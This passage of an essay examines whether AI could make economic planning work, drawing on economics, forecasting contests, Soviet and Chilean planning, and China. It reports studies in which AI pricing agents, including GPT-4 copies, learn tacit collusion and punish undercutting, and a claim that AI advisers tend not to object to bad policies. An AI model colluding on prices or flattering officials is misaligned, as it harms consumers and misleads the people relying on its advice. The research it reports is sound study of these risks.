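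AI agents don't necessarily mislead whenever they can. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight language models in a game where an adviser wants the listener to choose a somewhat higher number than the true one. Theory predicts that such advisers will be deliberately vague. The models instead reported the true number plus the amount by which they wanted it raised, so a listener who knew that amount could subtract it. But vagueness wouldn't have helped the advisers in this test, so we can't infer what the models would do when it would help. A planner could require everyone to use an honest agent, but then people would have a reason to lie to their own agents.

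The planner could give most weight to behaviour that is hard to fake, such as spending a limited income on the product itself. But even purchases become less informative if the planner uses them to set later prices. A woman willing to pay $80 for a shirt may not buy it at that price if she expects to be charged $80 every time afterwards. In a market she could go to another shop, but a planner that supplied every shop could charge her $80 in all of them.

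## Can markets be forecast and steered?

Anyone who wants to steer an economy has to predict how people will respond to the steering, because people read forecasts, guess what the government will do next, and change their own plans. Engineers sending a spacecraft to Saturn don't have this problem. Saturn's gravity stays the same whatever they plan, so they can steer with a model they finished before launch.

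### When a policy breaks the pattern behind it

The American economist Robert Lucas made the best-known version of this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Suppose that in some country, with everything in percent,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If prices rise faster than workers expected when they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms sell, so firms hire more people. Suppose everyone has expected inflation of 2 percent for years. An economist finds that in those years unemployment was 5 percent when inflation was 2 percent, and 4 percent when inflation was 4 percent. She advises the government that inflation of 6 percent would bring unemployment down to 3 percent and keep it there.

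In the first year she is right. Then workers start to expect 6 percent inflation and ask for wages to match, and unemployment goes back to 5 percent. To get it down to 3 percent again, the government would need inflation of 10 percent, and later 14 percent. The pattern in the old data was real, but it depended on expectations that the policy changed. Goodhart's law describes a similar failure in measures that become targets.

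Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned of this in the late 1960s. In 1975 the United States had inflation of about 9 percent and unemployment of 8.5 percent, though a jump in oil prices was part of the cause.

Lucas wanted economists to predict the effects of a new policy by modeling how people make decisions and working out how those decisions would change under it. A more capable AI could probably do this much better than economists do now. But it would still have little evidence about policies that nobody has tried, and people might respond differently once they knew an AI was setting the policy.

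### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose farmers plant more cotton when a trusted forecaster predicts a high price, so that next year's price per kilogram is $3 minus the forecast. A forecast of $2 then produces a price of $1, and only a forecast of $1.50 comes true. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that such a forecast always exists if people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast and the outcome stays within fixed limits. So publishing a forecast needn't make it wrong, but the forecaster has to know how the farmers will react.

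In other cases there may be several forecasts that would come true, or none. If a trusted forecaster predicts that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and it fails. If the forecaster predicts that the bank is safe, they leave their money there and it survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so the forecaster is choosing what happens. But if a forecast of congestion at a port sends every ship elsewhere, and a forecast of a clear port brings them all in, no public forecast can be right. The forecaster could send each ship a private instruction instead, but that would be directing traffic rather than forecasting it.

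A superintelligence might recognise these situations sooner than a person would. But if everyone acted on its forecasts, it would steer the economy even if its only job was to give advice.

### Why prices can't reveal everything

Planners and forecasters both get information from market prices. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that prices cannot contain all available information if it costs something to gather. Suppose a trader can pay for satellite images that show the size of the cotton crop. If the price of cotton already reflected everything in the images, neither she nor anyone else would gain by buying them. But if nobody bought them, nobody's trades would put that information into the price.

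In their model, some people trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and this partly hides what informed traders know. Traders buy information until its benefit just covers its cost. If some traders buy it and others don't, then

uncertainty of those who see only the price ÷ uncertainty of those who bought the information = e^(2ac)

Here uncertainty means the variance of the asset's value, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and c is the cost of the information. If a × c is 0.1, people who rely on the price face 22 percent more uncertainty than people who buy the information. If AI cuts the cost of analysing satellite images by 90 percent, the gap shrinks to 2 percent. Cheaper analysis therefore makes prices more accurate, but a gap remains as long as information costs anything. If a planner relied on market prices but took away the profits from better information, the prices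 would become less accurate.

Competition between forecasters also limits prediction. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The best strategy is to choose at random, so even a player who understands the opponent's reasoning perfectly can't predict the next choice. Traders who profit by outguessing one another are sometimes in the same position, and then making them all more intelligent doesn't help any of them predict the others.

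### How well does AI forecast now?

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest covering a wide variety of events, for the first time. Another AI came second, according to Agence France-Presse's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he changed his mind while the contest was still running and bots held three of the top five places.

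Metaculus also compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on a separate set of questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished the summer ahead by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

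These contests cover far more than economics. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful test on economic data. Four language models with web search estimated 16 American indicators every hour before their official release, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. Their estimates were compared with the median estimate of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg, with more weight given to indicators that usually move the stock market. On a scale where 0 means as good as the economists and 1 is perfect, GPT-5 scored 0.004, which is effectively a tie with the economists. The other three models did somewhat worse.

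The models did well on industrial production and housing and badly on inflation. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second price index accounted for 87 percent of the average model's shortfall. In simulated betting on consumer price inflation, a forecast from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland beat all four models. This weakness would be a problem for an adviser to a central bank, but all four models date from 2025, and even one of these improved when it was organised as a team. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested that model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, alone and then with one copy doing research and another checking it. It scored −0.080 alone and 0.020 as a team. The team's forecasts were closer to the economists' and more often right about the direction, but two months of releases is a small sample.

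Some of AI's forecasting success may come from copying market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system did as well as the market but no better. The system's explanation of one forecast showed that it had relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to stress this, but the concern is sound because a forecaster who repeats the market price may be accurate and still tell a planner nothing new. Elsewhere the evidence for AI is stronger. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with people who have excellent forecasting records, on a benchmark that includes economic and financial data.

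Policymakers mostly need conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to inflation if they raised interest rates and what would happen if they didn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers have yet to establish. These forecasts are hard to score because only one of the two policies happens. Central banks also tend to raise rates when they expect inflation, so a model can correctly predict that high rates and high inflation go together and still be wrong about how rates affect inflation.

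Some evidence suggests that machines forecast worst when policy changes. *LGB+* (2026) compares statistical and machine-learning models with a long-running survey of professional forecasters, and finds that human judgement has an advantage when a policy shift changes how the economy behaves, as Lucas would have expected. But those models learn from tables of past data, whereas a language model can read the central bank's announcement as soon as it appears.

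### What do central banks let AI do?

Central banks use AI to read documents, sort data and estimate what is happening in the economy. The European Central Bank (ECB) has a system called Athena that helps bank supervisors search and analyse text. ECB economists have also used machine learning to estimate the range of likely inflation. The Atlanta branch of the Federal Reserve publishes a running estimate of economic growth from a statistical model, without staff adjustments.

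People still vote on interest rates. Michele Bullock, governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, said in a September 2025 lecture that her bank was not using AI to set monetary policy. The idea of automating the decision is older than modern AI. Milton Friedman suggested replacing the Federal Reserve with a computer that would increase the money supply at a steady rate. He wanted a predictable rule, so the computer would not have needed any intelligence.

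An AI that relied on market forecasts to set interest rates would face a problem that Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford identified in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997). Suppose the AI adjusts rates until traders forecast inflation of exactly 2 percent. If traders trust it to succeed, they will always forecast 2 percent, whatever is happening in the economy. Their forecast then contains no information that the AI could use to set rates, so it needs its own evidence, such as wages and factory orders.

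### Could AI replace the president's economists?

In October 2026, Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, launched Econvitals, an economic data and analysis website he had built in his spare time, mostly with Claude. He told Axios that if he ran the council today and had to choose between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, also quotes his view that AI with fact-checking agents is more reliable on facts than any human. Furman conceded that it was less creative than the best people and couldn't deal with Congress or the press.

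*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collects objections from former officials. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under Joe Biden, said that presidents want to know how a new jobs report fits their agenda and that day's trip to Iowa, and that AI is bad at reading a room. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, asked where senior advisers would come from if nobody hired junior ones. Casey Mulligan, who served under Donald Trump, had built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices then needed more economists, because faster research increased demand for it.

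Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, claimed that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35 staff of the Council of Economic Advisers did. He thought AI could do 95 percent of his junior job there in the 1990s, which was mainly analysis and drafting, but not the chair's job, which is mainly briefing, testifying and persuading.

Sahm's most serious objection is that the council's main purpose is to stop bad policies, and that AI models, unlike people, tend not to point these out. 凤凰网's *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, summarises this argument from her reply in Bloomberg Opinion. Kenneth Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was to write a memo at the council in the 1960s against widening the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. Sahm found that economists on loan from universities objected more often than political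 appointees, because they had less to lose.

An AI has no career to lose either, so it could in principle be even blunter. But a White House that dislikes an AI's objections can rewrite its instructions or switch to a more agreeable model, which is easier than replacing 20 economists who talk to journalists. Neither side tested this, for example by giving officials unlabelled memos from economists and an AI and seeing which caught more mistakes. Furman's claim is plausible for work that the council already knows how to do. It is weaker for questions like Obama's about why so many Americans still couldn't find $400 in an emergency after years of recovery, because, as Sahm recalled, nobody had a good answer for AI to reproduce.

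### Algorithms that learn not to compete

The examples so far involve one AI adviser or forecaster at a time, but if thousands of firms use AI, their systems also react to one another. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello studied a small version of this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two simulated firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make. Each would charge about 1.47 if they competed and about 1.92 if they formed a perfect cartel.

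Each firm's algorithm could choose among 15 prices, and remembered only the prices from the previous round. It kept a table with a value, Q, for every price it could charge after every possible pair of previous prices. After each round it updated one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + 0.95 × best Q available next round)

Here α sets how fast the algorithm learns, and 0.95 is the weight it gives to the future. At first it tried prices largely at random, and then it increasingly chose the price with the highest Q. The programmers didn't tell it to cooperate, and the two algorithms couldn't communicate except through their prices.

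In a typical experiment, the algorithms took about 850,000 rounds to settle down and earned about 85 percent of the extra profit that a cartel would make. If competition gave each firm a profit of $100, a cartel would give each about $151 in this market, and the algorithms made about $144. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds. Each algorithm had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels stop their members from lowering prices. The algorithms' share of the extra profit fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

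Real firms can't wait 850,000 rounds while their software sets bad prices. Prices also depend heavily on the software's design. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that similar algorithms charged much more competitive prices if they also learned from what they would have earned at prices they hadn't tried.

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market, because pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu didn't know which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as faster reactions to rivals. The 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* reports that profit margins rose by 9 percent at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. Where there were just two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted it and rose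 by 28 percent if both did. The increase took about a year to appear, which suggests that the algorithms were learning. The researchers inferred adoption, so some of their dates may be wrong. But if the software didn't weaken competition, it is hard to explain why margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations had adopted it.

Language models need far less practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave GPT-4 the same kind of pricing task in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Within 300 rounds, two copies were charging well above the competitive price, and they wrote about avoiding price wars in their plans. Neither version of the instructions mentioned collusion, but small differences between them had a large effect on prices. Laws against price-fixing agreements are hard to apply here because there is no agreement.

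### Fifteen models and one asset

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied a different danger, that AI systems will follow one another into a bubble. They repeated a 2008 experiment on human volunteers with 15 language models. Six participants predict the price of an asset for 50 rounds and earn more the closer they get. Their predictions also determine demand, so the price in each round is

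price = (average prediction for the next round + 3) ÷ 1.05

The asset pays a dividend of 3 per round and the interest rate is 5 percent, so it is worth 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60. If everyone predicts 60, the price is 60. But if everyone predicts 100, the price is about 98, so the wrong prediction turns out to be nearly right. The participants know the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula that sets the price.

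People produced bubbles in five of the six original markets, with prices more than five times what the asset was worth. When all six participants were copies of one model, five of the 15 models also produced bubbles, although one did so in only 40 percent of runs. Three models, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Google's Gemini, kept the price at or very near the asset's value of 60. The other seven avoided bubbles but made other systematic errors. Some reasoning ability was necessary for a bubble, since Qwen3-14B produced bubbles only with its reasoning switched on.

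Saxena and colleagues then put six different models into one market. Only two of the models formed bubbles on their own, but about half of the 50 mixed-market runs produced one. Some bubbles appeared after 25 calm rounds. A regulator who had tested each model separately would have expected the four steadier ones to prevent these bubbles.

In markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B, the steadier models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, both began by predicting 60 but switched to following the trend because it would earn them more. Gemini was the better forecaster. It anticipated the others' predictions and earned an average of 536 points a round, against 320 for GPT-5 Mini. But it also made prices swing more, while GPT-5 Mini made them swing less.

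The experiment leaves out much of what limits bubbles in real markets. For example, participants couldn't bet against an overpriced asset, and they earned points for predicting the price whether or not it reflected the asset's value. Newer models might all recognise that the asset is worth 60, but even a perfect forecaster would have to predict a high price if everyone else did, because the price depends on the other participants' predictions.

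### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent and largely recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the flash crash. Two US regulators begin their account of it with a fund that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. The fund's program set its selling rate at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

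High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly tried to resell them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers. The fund's program was working as instructed, and as far as anyone knows, the other programs were too.

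The fall stopped when the exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. That gave other buyers time to return, and the price began to recover. Individual shares traded erratically for several more minutes, and some sold for a cent or for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash but had made it worse. More intelligent programs might have noticed that volume was a poor guide to demand, but the pause worked without anyone having to understand what was happening.

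On ordinary days, algorithms seem to make markets work better. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld, studied the New York Stock Exchange's gradual introduction of automated price quotes in 2003. It found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, particularly for shares in large companies, which makes trading cheaper. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014), by Jonathan Brogaard, Hendershott and Ryan Riordan, found that high-frequency traders tended to push prices towards their lasting level and to trade against temporary pricing errors.

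Both results concern how quickly prices absorb information that somebody already has. In *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (2018), Brian Weller studied whether algorithms also affect how much information people gather. He found that stocks with more algorithmic trading had prices that contained less information ahead of earnings reports. A likely reason is the one Grossman and Stiglitz gave. If fast algorithms detect an informed trader's orders and move the price before she has finished buying, she earns less from her research and has less reason to do it.

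## What happened when governments planned economies?

The Soviet Union planned most of its economy from 1928 until shortly before it collapsed in 1991. This was the longest test of whole-economy planning in a large industrial country, but other factors also affected the result. Soviet planners did much of the work by hand and under a dictatorship, and the country went through a devastating war.

### How Gosplan balanced steel

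Gosplan's main tool was the material balance, a table that compared the expected supply of one good with its expected uses. An annual plan came together roughly like this:

1. The party leadership chose priorities, such as more steel, and Gosplan turned them into provisional output targets.
2. Ministries divided the targets among their factories.
3. Factories replied with lists of the inputs they would need, and the ministries added these up.
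4. For each major good, Gosplan listed production, imports and stocks on one side of a table, and the needs of industry, the army, households and exporters on the other.
5. Where needs exceeded supplies, officials cut some of the needs, ordered imports or raised the output target.
6. The final plan gave each factory a target with the force of law, and supply agencies told it who would deliver its inputs.

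The fifth step is the hardest because most goods go into making other goods. Suppose that in the earlier example, where an economy makes only steel and electricity, a new railway needs ten more units of steel. If Gosplan raises the steel target by ten, the steelworks use up two of those units and need four more units of electricity, and the power stations then need more steel. To supply the railway, Gosplan must raise the targets by a total of 15 units of steel and about 6.7 units of electricity.

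Officials working with paper tables couldn't trace how every change affected thousands of goods. Herbert Levine, an American economist who studied the procedure in the 1950s, found that they mostly didn't try. To balance the tables, they told factories to use less input per tonne of output or cut supplies to low-priority users. These users were often makers of consumer goods, so households went short.

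By the 1970s, Gosplan was drawing up balances for roughly 2,000 groups of goods, while the state supply agency and the ministries handled many thousands more. If the country made 12 million distinct products, as Alec Nove reported, each Gosplan balance covered about 6,000 of them on average. The planned supply of steel pipe could match the planned demand while a factory still waited for pipe of the right diameter. Factories therefore hoarded materials and employed *tolkachi*, or "pushers", who travelled to barter and plead for missing parts. The plan depended partly on this unofficial trade, so even the Soviet economy doesn't show how planning works without exchange.

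### Why did Soviet growth slow down?

Western estimates put Soviet economic growth at a little under 6 percent a year in the 1950s, about 5 percent in the 1960s, and about 2 percent by the early 1980s. These estimates are well below the official Soviet figures. The state had grown the economy quickly by moving people from farms into factories and spending heavily on machines. This worked while there were still underused workers to move and proven foreign technologies to copy.

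William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. Robert Allen, however, argues in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that the Soviet Union did well compared with other countries that were similarly poor in the 1920s. He blames its later slowdown partly on bad investment decisions, such as spending heavily on old factories. These accounts can both be right, since they mostly concern different decades. But the early growth coincided with forced collectivisation and a famine that killed millions, a loss that output figures don't measure.

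In the IMF's *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey argues that planners could run standardised operations but floundered when nobody knew which technology would succeed. The Soviet Union built its own version of Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, on the edge of Moscow, yet collapsed just as the computer revolution took off. Frey sees a milder version of this pattern in Japan and Western Europe, where close coordination helped countries catch up but then hindered new inventions. That comparison weakens the case against planning in particular, because Japan and France were market economies and growth tends to slow in any country that runs out of technologies to copy.

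### The network that ministries didn't want

Viktor Glushkov's proposed computer network, OGAS, might have shown whether better computing could help planners. Benjamin Peters describes the project in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). Glushkov wanted a main computer centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Planners would have received production data as it came in, instead of waiting for paper reports. He estimated that the network would cost 20 billion roubles over 15 years and return several times as much.

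The network would also have changed who controlled information. The Central Statistical Administration and the Ministry of Finance competed over who would run it, and factory managers had reason to fear a system that could reveal their hidden stocks. Some economists opposed it because they preferred market reforms, which would cost less. When the Politburo, the party's top committee, considered the proposal in October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, reportedly said he had seen computers put to better use on a poultry farm, where they controlled lights and music to increase egg production.

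The Politburo put off OGAS, the national computer network, but let ministries build their own systems, often with machines that couldn't exchange data. Soviet computers and telephone lines were poor, so politics wasn't the only obstacle. But the United States had begun linking university computers a year earlier with modest equipment, and Soviet engineers had already built networks for air defence. OGAS is good evidence that officials may block a system that threatens their power. Because nobody built it, we can't tell much about whether it would have improved the plans.

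### Chile's telex machines

Chile built a system called Cybersyn to help manage its nationalised industries, though it was much smaller than its reputation suggests. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government was nationalising industry faster than it could find people to manage it, so Fernando Flores, a young official, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help. Eden Medina describes the project in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

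The government had few computers, but it found about 400 unused telex machines in storage. Factories used these machines, which send typed messages over a wire, to report figures such as output and staff absences to Santiago, where a mainframe computer ran a program called Cyberstride. The program compared each figure with its recent history and estimated whether a change was a blip, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. If something looked wrong, the factory's managers heard about it first. Officials above them were to hear only if the managers hadn't fixed it within an agreed time.

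The best-known part of Cybersyn was a hexagonal operations room with seven swivel chairs, which had buttons in their armrests for changing the displays. The room looked futuristic, but its charts were hand-drawn slides. It was a prototype, finished around the end of 1972, and the government never used it to run the economy.

In October 1972 truck owners went on strike, hoping to bring the government down. Officials sent about 2,000 messages a day over the telex network to find out which roads were open, where trucks were available and what each area lacked. One official said that the government kept essential supplies moving with about 200 trucks while some 40,000 drivers were on strike. People managed this by exchanging quick messages, without relying on Cyberstride or the operations room. The strike ended in November, only after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

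The software was less impressive. Medina describes a cement factory manager who learned he was running short of coal and went to the mine to sort it out himself. Several days later, the computer centre sent him a warning about a possible coal shortage.

A military coup ended the project in September 1973, less than two years after Beer's first visit. *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), from the American free-market group FEE, counts Cybersyn as a failure of central planning, citing Chile's price controls on thousands of goods and the spread of shortages and black markets. Those were failures of economic policy, but Cybersyn didn't set prices, and by May 1973 only about a quarter of the nationalised companies had joined it to any degree. Chile also faced soaring inflation and a hostile United States. The strike shows that fast communication helps in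 an emergency, but the rest of the project was too short and incomplete to provide much evidence for or against central planning.

### Planning for war

American factories produced about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Many economists who would never recommend planning in peacetime accept that it worked during the war, although the first attempts went badly. Military officers gave contracts priority ratings, and suppliers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. But officers gave so many contracts top ratings that those ratings soon meant little, and officials had to create higher ones.

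In November 1942, the War Production Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which replaced much of its earlier system. Under the plan, the board rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. The army, the navy and other agencies stated how much of each metal they needed, and the board divided the expected supply among them. Each agency passed its share to its main contractors, who passed part of it to their suppliers. Because nearly every weapon needed at least one of the three metals, officials could control total production without planning the production of every part.

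The planners also had to check that the goals were possible. In 1942 the economists Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan used the new national income accounts to calculate that the military's programme for 1943, worth about $93 billion, was more than the economy could produce. They had enough independence to tell the generals this, though it was unwelcome. The army's head of supply dismissed their work, but the military eventually cut the programme to about $80 billion.

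Several conditions made wartime planning in the United States easier than planning in peacetime. The government was the main customer and, unlike shoppers choosing T-shirts, knew roughly what it wanted. Nearly 15 percent of American workers had no regular job in 1940, so much of the new output didn't require producing less of something else. Private firms did most of the production for profit, using designs and skills they had developed in competitive markets. People accepted rationing because they expected it to end.

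Wartime planning produced a lot without being especially efficient. Alexander Field argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that manufacturing productivity fell during the war, as firms rushed into unfamiliar products and waited for scarce materials. Ely Devons, who helped plan British aircraft production, described in *Planning in Practice* (1950) how hard it was to match the output of engines, propellers and airframes, even within a single ministry. Wartime planning is strong evidence that a state can shift an economy towards one urgent goal, but weak evidence that a state could run one for the benefit of consumers who want different things.

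### What is China proposing?

China began moving from central planning to markets in the late 1970s, and in 1992 its leaders officially called the new system a "socialist market economy". AI has made some Chinese writers wonder whether planning should be tried again. In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, predicted that planning would grow over the next three decades because data would make the market's invisible hand visible. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) uses his remarks to introduce a reply by Boettke and Rosolino Candela. The legal scholar Feng Xiang, quoted by the University at Buffalo, claimed that AI offers "a real alternative to the market signals" used to justify laissez-faire.

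The most concrete proposal came from economists at Sichuan University in 2017. According to Boing Boing's *Chinese economists say Big Data can replace markets in planned economies* (2017), they wanted the state to own all substantial assets and to combine machine-learning forecasts with managed online marketplaces modelled on eBay and Alibaba. Their plan resembles Lange's scheme with better data, because buyers and sellers would still reveal some of what they want.

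Interest rose again in 2026. According to Vesti.ru's *ИИ-коммунизм*, The Economist wrote in August that Chinese economists were seriously considering AI as a way to prevent the shortages that occurred under Gosplan. The Russian report adds that some of these economists have links to state planning. But it relies on another Russian outlet's article and names no Chinese economist or paper, so readers can't tell how many people hold this view or exactly what they propose. It also quotes Acemoglu as a cautious supporter, although he had rejected "AI socialism" three years earlier.

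*AI kan hota Kinas kommunistparti* (Stenlund, 2026) summarises a different concern from the magazine's leader of 6 August, that AI will change society so deeply that it could become a political problem for the Chinese Communist Party.

Academic work from Beijing is more careful than talk of "AI communism" suggests. In *数据、算法、算力要素赋能智能经济的理论逻辑与实践路径*, the Peking University economist Feng Ke (2026) treats data, algorithms and computing power as new factors of production, alongside traditional ones such as land and labour. He wants policymakers to improve how these are allocated, but he also wants to turn them into capital, which would give markets more to trade.

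In *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (2025), Heng-fu Zou of Beijing's Central University of Finance and Economics goes further in defending markets. He accepts that AI strengthens the case for some planning, for instance in logistics. But he thinks people would still hide the truth and game their targets, and someone would still have to choose the goals. He concludes that planning with AI works best inside a competitive economy guided by prices.

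*China’s AI boom is reviving Marxist economics*, an essay by former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis reprinted in Pearls and Irritations, describes Marxist economists he has met in China. They hope that automated supply chains will make goods so cheap that prices hardly matter. Cheap goods would make planning mistakes less harmful, but a city would still have to choose between a data centre and a hospital on the same plot of land, even if robots could build either one cheaply.

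### What China has actually done

China's government mostly plans for wider use of AI and has not handed planning over to it. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued "AI+" guidelines that aim for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026 and covering 2026 to 2030, does not set output quotas for each factory. DigiChina's *Forum* calls it a central orienting document, with technology targets and signs of the tools the government will use to reach them.

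China's 2026 Government Work Report, the premier's annual policy statement, included the goal of building an "intelligent economy" for the first time. Li Ziyan (2026), in *两会解读：智能经济首入报告，人工智能开启增长新逻辑*, interprets this as a change in AI's role, from a tool that firms add to their work to what drives the whole economy. The phrase is ambitious, but Li's examples include quality inspection in factories and customer service robots in shops, which have little to do with the central planning done by Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency.

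The Chinese state steers a great deal of investment. According to China Leadership Monitor, it does this through directed credit, subsidised land and energy, government purchasing and industrial policy. China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* reports that Cheng Shi, an economist at the country's largest bank, thinks state control of financial capital will help China win. Cheng works for a state bank, so he is not a neutral source, but the government clearly can put money behind a chosen technology quickly.

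China's government has struggled to stop provinces from all choosing the same industries. A Jamestown Foundation article quotes Xi Jinping complaining that new projects were always about AI, computing power and electric vehicles. "Should every province in the country really be developing in these directions?" he asked officials. Local leaders had followed Beijing's priorities and ended up duplicating each other's projects. A national AI planner could easily spot this kind of overlap, as Xi did, but provincial leaders would still want the projects that please Beijing and bring jobs to their own province.

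China's government has also begun to worry about adopting AI too quickly. In August 2026, Semafor's *Beijing looks to cutting-edge technology to revive flagging growth* (2026) reported that, as growth slowed, the authorities preferred wider use of advanced technology to more public spending. Two months later, the State Council told local governments to be careful about how quickly they bring AI into labour-intensive industries. In *China's AI Jobs Problem*, Farquharson (2026) considers it new for such a senior body to call for caution so clearly, though overall policy still favours adoption.

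Some critics doubt that China's system can get the most from AI. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* argues that an industrial revolution needs secure property rights, enforceable contracts and strong demand, and that none has ever begun outside advanced democratic capitalism. The historical claim is shaky, because few people in Britain could vote when its industrial revolution began. The argument about demand is stronger. A state that directs money to factories can raise output without giving households enough income to buy it, and forecasting what households want will not raise their income.

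### Which failures could AI change?

Slow calculation probably wasn't the main cause of Soviet stagnation. The economy grew fast in the 1950s, when planners had hardly any computers, and growth had slowed by the 1980s even though they had thousands. The economy had become more complicated by then, which explains some of the slowdown. Computers could now trace the effects of ten extra units of steel through millions of products in seconds, but it is hard to argue that more computing power alone would have reversed the trend.

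AI could help more with missing and late information. According to Vesti.ru, tinned seaweed piled up in Soviet shops because planners in the early 1980s ordered mass production of a cheap food that few people wanted. An AI with daily sales data would have detected the surplus within weeks. A modern sensor could have alerted the Chilean cement factory to its problem before the manager found it. Neither improvement would have shown planners which new food people would like better.

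Bad incentives are harder to fix because they affect the data itself. During China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign that began in 1958, local officials competed to report enormous harvests. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes and later cut the figure to about 200 million. In 1959, relying on inflated reports, the state took about 40 percent of a much smaller harvest. The famine that followed killed at least 15 million people, and by many estimates 30 million or more. Satellites and AI can now estimate a harvest without asking local officials, so officials would find it much harder to exaggerate one. But these tools alone couldn't fix the ratchet effect or the soft budget constraint, because those problems come from how planners use accurate information.

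Advanced AI would affect political failures the least. The Soviet census of 1937 counted about 162 million people, millions fewer than the leadership had expected, partly because of the famine. Stalin suppressed the results, and the police arrested the statisticians in charge. In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned Mao Zedong in a private letter about the damage the Great Leap was doing. Mao dismissed him and continued the campaign.

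## Where do algorithms already allocate resources?

The electricity grid that PJM Interconnection runs across 13 U.S. states and Washington, D.C., is probably the closest thing to Lange's planning board in operation today. Every few minutes, PJM's software calculates how much each power station should produce and what electricity is worth at each location. Some auctions and organ exchanges also depend on algorithms, and large retailers use them to stock thousands of stores. Each of these systems allocates a limited set of resources, and none comes close to planning a whole economy.

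### How a grid operator sets prices

A grid needs close coordination because supply has to match demand at every moment, and one overloaded line can cut off a whole region. In *Learning Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch*, Chen, Park and colleagues (2021) describe the routine at MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States:

1. The owners of power stations submit offers for the next day, stating what they would charge. They can ask for a different price each hour.
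2. At 10 a.m., software chooses which stations to switch on in each hour of the next day. It then calculates their output and the prices, which MISO posts at about 1 p.m.
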